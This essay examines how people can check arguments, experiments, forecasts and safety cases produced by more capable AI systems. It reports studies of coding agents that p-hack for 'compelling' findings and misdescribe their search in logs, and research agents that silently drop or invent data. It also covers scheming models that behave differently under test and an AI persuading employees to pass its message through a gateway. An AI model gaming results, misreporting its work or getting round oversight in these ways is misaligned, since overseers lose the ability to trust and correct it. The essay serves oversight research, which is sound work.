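The judges could see the whole problem from the start, so the critic helped by pointing to something they could check, such as an input for which a program gives the wrong output, rather than by supplying hidden evidence. In the two combinations without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A single critique also worked about as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits what we know about certificates, in that a judge can use a counterexample without trusting the critic who found it.

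In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development. They then showed the participants a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

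The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, so the gap between the final figures, 57.6 and 48.8 per cent, could easily be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence. Still, after hearing both sides, people chose the wrong statement 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the test for this gave a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of an effect.

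When language models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop may be due to chance. Developers can also use the verdicts to train models, with mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training with debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored. In another study they cite, by Wells and colleagues, debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

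Most of these experiments use questions with known answers. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, argue that debate is most valuable where better reasoning could overturn any position. But it is hard to tell whether a debate on questions of that kind has improved anything. In their system, each model tries to raise its position's score, which is the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. One claim held with complete certainty scores 0.5, while ten claims with an average strength of 0.6 score about 0.55. Opponents can weaken the claims by attacking them, but the formula still rewards a presenter for collecting many moderately good points, which is what Yudkowsky's clever arguer does.

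### Flaws that nobody can locate

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose a presenter divides a question into 1,000 smaller ones and gets one wrong, and the conclusion depends on that answer. Each answer would take a month to check, and an opponent who guesses which one is wrong has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In the worst case, the presenter can't find the mistake either, so cross-examination won't reveal it. The judge learns little from the opponent's failure to find a flaw, because the opponent would also fail if the argument were sound.

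*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to locate the mistake. The presenter, now called the prover, still divides the question into smaller ones. The opponent, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller answer is right. The prover can challenge these estimates, and the debate then moves on to the answers in dispute.

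In our example, an estimator who knows that there is one mistake, but not where, can give each of the 1,000 answers a probability of 0.999. A prover who doesn't know where the mistake is cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong. The doubts add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and by Adams's bound, premises with that much total doubt guarantee nothing about the conclusion. So the presenter gains nothing by hiding a mistake so well that nobody can find it.

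This protection can also hurt honest presenters, because an estimator who can't check the answers may have the same doubts about a correct argument that needs all 1,000 of them to be right. The guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions would still hold despite small errors in the estimates, just as "at least 600 of them are Democrats" still held despite a few wrong answers in the telephone survey. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters, so we can't infer from it how well real models would play either part.

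### Is control more important than deduction?

Perhaps what protects a checker is control over the choice of evidence, and it matters much less whether an argument is deductive or inductive. We can test this idea by comparing how often a false claim passes when the checker draws the evidence and when the presenter picks it:

| Evidence | Checker draws at random | Presenter picks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Miller–Rabin trials of 4,294,967,297 | Less than 1 in a million | Always passes |
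| Twenty rounds of Freivalds's test on a wrong product | Less than 1 in a million | Always passes |
| 300 records from a large database with 1 per cent errors | About 5 per cent | Always passes |
| Division by a number that is not a factor | Never passes | Never passes |

The idea is partly right. The primality test, the matrix test and the audit are all inductive, and each provides strong evidence if the checker controls what is tested and none otherwise. In the earlier example with fifty flawed drafts, only 80 per cent of accepted proofs were sound, so a checker who reads a long proof there has weaker grounds for its conclusion than one who runs ten random trials.

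A checker who divides a number by a claimed factor doesn't need to control the presenter's choice of evidence, because that choice makes no difference to the result. Deduction is therefore most useful where control is hardest to get. Control also requires knowing what to draw from and how often a false claim would fail. For prime numbers, we know this rate only because Rabin proved that at least three quarters of the possible trials expose a composite number. Nobody has proved anything similar about drugs or listed every way a drug could cause harm, so a checker who draws at random from existing drug trials may be drawing only from trials that would never have found the problem.

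## Which arguments from a more capable AI can a checker accept as presented?

To correct for a presenter's choices, the checker needs some idea of how many there were. In an earlier example, a test with a false positive rate of one in a million remained strong evidence as long as the presenter could not have made more than 1,000 attempts. But if each of the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem made a hundred attempts at such a test, there would be a million attempts in total. The chance of at least one false positive would then be about 63 per cent, so a success would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6.

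A more capable AI can also search through evidence, premises and framings that the checker has never thought of, so the checker can't estimate how many the AI rejected, or why. A sound proof-checking kernel, by contrast, accepts the same proofs whoever submits them. A more capable AI may be better at finding proofs, but it can't get the kernel to accept an invalid one unless it finds a bug.

What a checker can accept therefore depends on the kind of argument:

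| Argument | What the checker must trust | What the AI could leave out | What would make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a statement the checker wrote or understands | The kernel, the axioms and the checker's reading of the statement | Nothing that affects the theorem | A second, independent kernel accepts it |
| Certificate | The checker's own calculation | Better solutions than the one it shows | The checker runs the calculation with its own software |
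| Informal proof | The readers who found no mistake | Details of hard steps, failed drafts, other readers' objections | Someone formalises it, or independent experts read it and know how many attempts there were |
| Valid argument from disputed premises | All the premises together | Evidence against a premise, rival arguments | The premises survive an opponent's search for a false one |
| Experiment the AI ran | The data, the code and the choice of analysis | Other analyses, failed runs, discarded data | The checker fixes the analysis in advance, or replays the AI |
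| Survey of literature | The search and the summaries | Contrary studies | The checker sets the search rule and samples the exclusions |
| Forecast | The AI's record and its motives | Forecasts that failed, reasons for doubt | The AI commits to all its forecasts, and someone scores them |
| Philosophical or policy argument | The checker's own judgement | Objections and other framings | The checker hears an opponent and can verify the main claims |

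### Proofs and certificates

A checker can accept a formal proof as presented if the checker understands the statement being proved. The only choice left to the AI is whether to deliver a proof. If the checker asks for one and gets nothing, the AI may have failed to find a proof or may have withheld one. So when the AI has a stake in the answer, not receiving a proof is poor evidence that the statement is false.

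Certificates are just as safe for the claims they certify, but the claim may be weaker than the checker wants. Suppose an AI says that a van can visit 50 towns in under 2,000 kilometres, and gives a route of 1,950. The checker can accept this after adding up the distances with its own software, since it would otherwise have to trust a program supplied by the AI. But the AI may know a route of 1,600 kilometres and have withheld it because the longer one passes its owner's petrol stations. To rule that out, the checker has to ask for proof that no route is much shorter.

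The checker depends on readers to verify an informal proof, and a more capable AI may write proofs that few people can follow. Asking for a formal version is then often more practical than looking for better readers. If nobody can formalise the proof, the checker needs to know how many drafts there were, as in the earlier example with fifty drafts.

Formalising an argument from disputed premises would settle only whether it is valid. A checker can rate the premises before hearing the conclusion, so that the conclusion can't influence the ratings, but this doesn't address how the AI chose the premises. An opponent with abilities similar to the AI's is more likely to find the weak premise than a checker working alone.

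### Experiments run by AI

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often AI systems report effects that don't exist. They simulated trials of an imaginary programme to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as employment and earnings, recorded after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

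Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result (a p-value of at most 0.05) 54 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent of the time, and GPT-6-Luna for 97 of 99 data sets. A test chosen in advance would give a false positive about 5 per cent of the time. If the 18 measurements were independent, an agent that picked the best of them would get a significant result about 60 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60). GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna therefore probably searched over more than the measurements, perhaps by also varying which participants to include.

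Luna's findings provided almost no evidence of whether the programme worked. When Gunsilius and colleagues made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, Luna reported a significant result for every data set. But it also did so for 98 per cent of data sets when the programme had no effect, so a report of success from Luna has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. A test of employment chosen in advance detected the same effect 79 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of about 16. Luna was asked for a compelling finding, which encouraged it to select results, so these rates may not apply to neutral questions. But people with an interest in a result are likely to make this kind of request.

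Coding agents do have one advantage over human researchers, which is that a checker can reset them and run them again. Gunsilius and colleagues used this to correct the p-value. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then sort the samples by whether the p-value is at least as favourable as the one the agent reported. Next, they let fresh copies of the agent analyse samples from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If p is the reported p-value, a₁ the rate on favourable samples and a₀ the rate on the others, then

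corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

If there is no real effect, results this favourable occur with probability p, and the formula gives their share of the cases in which the agent would choose this analysis. If the results don't influence the choice, a₁ and a₀ are equal and the formula gives p.

In one application, Luna studied whether immigration reduces public support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, which had a p-value of 0.0123. Luna described the search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". On replay, however, it chose the same analysis for 79 of 500 favourable samples but only 32 of 500 others, so the replays were a better guide to the selection than the log. Correcting for this selection raises the p-value to about 0.030, which is still significant but weaker than Luna reported.

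In the simulated trials, the correction reduced Luna's false positives to about 5 per cent with 640 replays per data set, but it also missed more real effects. With 240 replays, it detected the employment effect in only half of the data sets.

The method assumes that nobody revised the prompt after seeing the data and that the agent describes its analysis accurately. It could also fail if an agent recognised a replay and behaved more carefully. In early experiments, agents noticed that the smaller samples did not match the documentation, so Gunsilius and colleagues changed the documentation too. A more capable agent might notice subtler signs of a replay.

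An agent that shows no sign of selecting results in one setting may still select them in another. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents told to adopt views for or against immigration tended to report results that matched those views. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect on support for welfare. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its assigned view. But GPT-6-Luna nearly always found something when asked for a compelling finding.

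Selection can also enter after the analysis, when the agent interprets the results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment that prompted agents to choose the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. The estimates hardly changed, but Claude Code's verdict on the hypothesis flipped. Another agent adopted a rule in 5 of 20 cases, instead of 1, that counted a significant result on either of two measures as support. If the two measures are independent, such a rule nearly doubles the false positive rate, from 5 to 9.75 per cent. A checker should therefore fix both the analysis and the rule for reaching a verdict in advance.

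The person using the agent often pushes it to leave out counterevidence. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) discusses agents that help people compare two versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing days with unfavourable results. One user told the agent that removing a certain date would make the result significant and asked it to find a valid reason to remove it.

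Systems that carry out whole research projects have more to leave out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Each system had to build a program that learns whether sequences of coloured shapes obey a hidden rule, a task invented so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each also had to choose 4 of 20 data sets of varying difficulty for evaluating its program. When The AI Scientist v2 was shown the best previous score on each data set, 47 per cent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty groups, compared with 18 per cent when it was not. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list.

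Both systems sometimes used only part of the data provided, or made up data, without saying so in the finished paper. Agent Laboratory did this in 2 of 20 runs. Luo and colleagues also found that both systems' internal scoring favoured projects with good results on the test data, even when the other results were weak. Researchers are supposed to keep test data for a final evaluation.

A language model that looked for such faults in the papers alone was right 51 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time. These systems date from 2025 and the rates will have changed, but a reader still can't learn about a discarded run from a paper that doesn't mention it. Complete logs are therefore worth demanding, although the model still made errors when it had them.

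### Surveys and forecasts

Suppose there are 40 good studies of a policy, 20 of them favourable. An AI could write a survey that describes 15 of the favourable studies and 3 of the others without any false citations. To prevent this, the checker can set the search terms and the rule for including studies, run the search itself, and ask the AI to justify each exclusion. The checker can then read a random sample of the excluded studies. If a tenth of the exclusions were unjustified, a sample of 30 would include none of them only about 4 per cent of the time. The survey would still omit any unpublished studies.

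A checker can't verify a forecast until its outcome is known. Before then, the forecast's credibility depends mainly on the forecaster's record, which an AI company can easily select from many copies of a model. If 1,024 copies guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, on average one will get all ten right. The checker therefore needs a record of every forecast from every copy, fixed before the events.

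The scoring also matters. The Brier score penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is lowest when p = q, so a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by being honest. But an AI with a stake in a decision could forecast honestly on 999 unimportant questions, mislead on the one that decides whether it gets more computing power, and receive only one bad score. A good record is therefore strong evidence only if the AI can't tell which forecasts will influence a decision, or has no stake in that decision.

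### Arguments that persuade

Philosophical and policy arguments usually contain the least that a checker can verify, and AI systems are already good at making them convincing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI systems shifted agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Among people who at first opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI.

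The experimenters told the persuaders which position to defend, so a persuader would have defended it whether or not it was right. The participants' change of mind is therefore very weak evidence of whether the proposals were good.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come largely from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to messages of human length, written at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the amount of factual content mattered more than tailoring the message to the listener.

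Accuracy seems to have mattered less than the number of claims. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Thirteen averages can't show what caused the effect, but the participants' ratings also suggest that accuracy mattered less. Their ratings of whether their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05.

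A checker can use the limit from this experiment and ask the AI for its three best points. This gives the checker time to verify them, though the AI still decides which three to present. Waiting before deciding might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the effects of good arguments may fade as well.

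The checker could also ask another AI to look for weaknesses in an argument. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, tested 18 models on 1,440 formal problems written in ASPIC+, the framework that separates strict from defeasible rules. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4 per cent of all problems but only 57.5 per cent of those that required finding where an argument failed and which defeaters were responsible. Its answers to these earned 93.6 per cent of the available partial credit, but a mostly correct answer can still miss the defeater that matters.

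Training may widen the gap between a model's ability to argue and its ability to judge arguments. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on new problems of the same kinds. Its success rate on problems that asked it to change a set of arguments, for instance to defeat or defend a claim, rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent. On problems that asked it to analyse the arguments, the rate rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent. This was a single training run, and part of the difference may come from how the training rewarded answers.

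These results don't show how well models judge real arguments. The problems are symbolic and supply all the relevant information, so the models never have to detect a missing fact. Deveci and colleagues also did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

### The argument that an AI system is safe

A company that wants to release an AI system has to argue that the system is safe, and usually combines several of these kinds of argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power (*Safety Cases for Frontier AI*). The developer presenting the case has a stake in its being accepted, and may use AI systems to run the tests and write parts of the case.

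The argument that a system is safe is simplest when the system cannot do serious harm. AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, has argued that capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, while models could not pose them. As capabilities grow, developers can no longer rely on that argument and have to argue instead that the system will not misuse its abilities, or that safeguards will stop it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability.

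OpenAI faced this problem during training too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it first wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model pursues the goals its developers intend.

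Such evidence is hard to get from ordinary tests. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer points out that a failure may be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss this about 90 per cent of the time. If people had ten million conversations with the model each day, it would make about 100 such attempts daily.

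The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) concerns systems that may scheme by hiding their capabilities and objectives while pursuing goals their developers did not intend. A model that can recognise a test can choose what the testers see, which makes it a presenter of the argument as well as its subject, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct this.

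In a report, Apollo and its co-authors sketched how a developer might use evaluations to argue that a system can't scheme, can't do serious harm by scheming, or can't get around its safeguards. In their post *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, they acknowledged that the report lacked details crucial to a strong case.

### Keeping the evidence at the base

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach to safety cases, Assurance 2.0, asks for deductive reasoning with evidence only at the base, and for a list of possible defeaters. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to analyse customer records without sending any of them outside. Its safety case might have three premises:

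1. Data can leave the company's computers only through one gateway.
2. The gateway passes a message only if two employees approve it.
3. Employees never approve a message that contains customer records.

It follows that no customer records will leave. This inference is valid, so the checker can concentrate on the premises. The first premise might rest on an inventory of network connections, the second on an inspection of the gateway's software, and the third on a trial in which employees screened messages containing hidden records.

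Each of these can have defeaters. The inventory may have missed a maintenance line that a contractor installed. Testers wrote the messages in the screening trial, whereas the agent can search for one that employees would overlook. The company should answer each objection with further evidence or state that a doubt remains.

This structure does not remove the problem of omission. "There is no other way out" resembles the premise that there is no other relevant information, which Hitchcock said no deductive argument could justify. A company could also choose which defeaters to list, answering 20 easy objections at length and leaving out the one it can't answer. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the related worry that asking people to build an argument for safety encourages motivated reasoning. The list is more useful if someone outside the company writes it and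 gains from finding an objection the company can't answer.

### Could proof be the main safeguard?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for relying on proof far more than this, as did David Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification has important limits as a way of making AI safe.

Proofs are attractive because they let a checker use a powerful AI's abilities without trusting the AI. A proof about a program also covers every possible input. If the gateway's software provably requires two approvals, it will require them even for a message too unusual to come up in testing, provided the hardware works.

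The hard part is stating what to prove. "Never pass a message without two approvals" is easy to write in a formal language, but "never help anyone make a dangerous virus" is hard because someone would have to specify which genetic sequences are dangerous, and nobody has a complete list. Greater capability makes this problem worse, because an AI that is good at finding proofs may also be good at finding dangerous sequences that the specification allows.

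Even a good specification has to refer to a model of the world. If a proof shows that harm is very unlikely according to the model, then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is correct) + P(the model is wrong).

Suppose the proof gives a first term of one in a million, but the checker thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The total is then about 1 per cent, and reducing the first term to one in a billion would barely change it. To lower the total, someone has to improve the model or gather more evidence for it, as with the bridge.

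A supporter of proof can reply that we should prove simple claims about the devices around an AI, which doesn't require modeling the AI or the whole world. This is the most convincing version of the proposal, because a short program such as the gateway's has a clear specification and the proof holds whatever the AI's goals are. Such a proof removes one place where a system might fail and lets people concentrate on the others.

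How much a formal proof of one premise helps depends on the other premises. Suppose the checker gives the three premises in the gateway example probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9. By Adams's bound, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.889. If a formal proof makes the second premise practically certain, the bound rises only to 0.89. The main weakness is the third premise, about the employees, because an AI that can't get past the gateway's software may still be able to persuade two people to approve its message.
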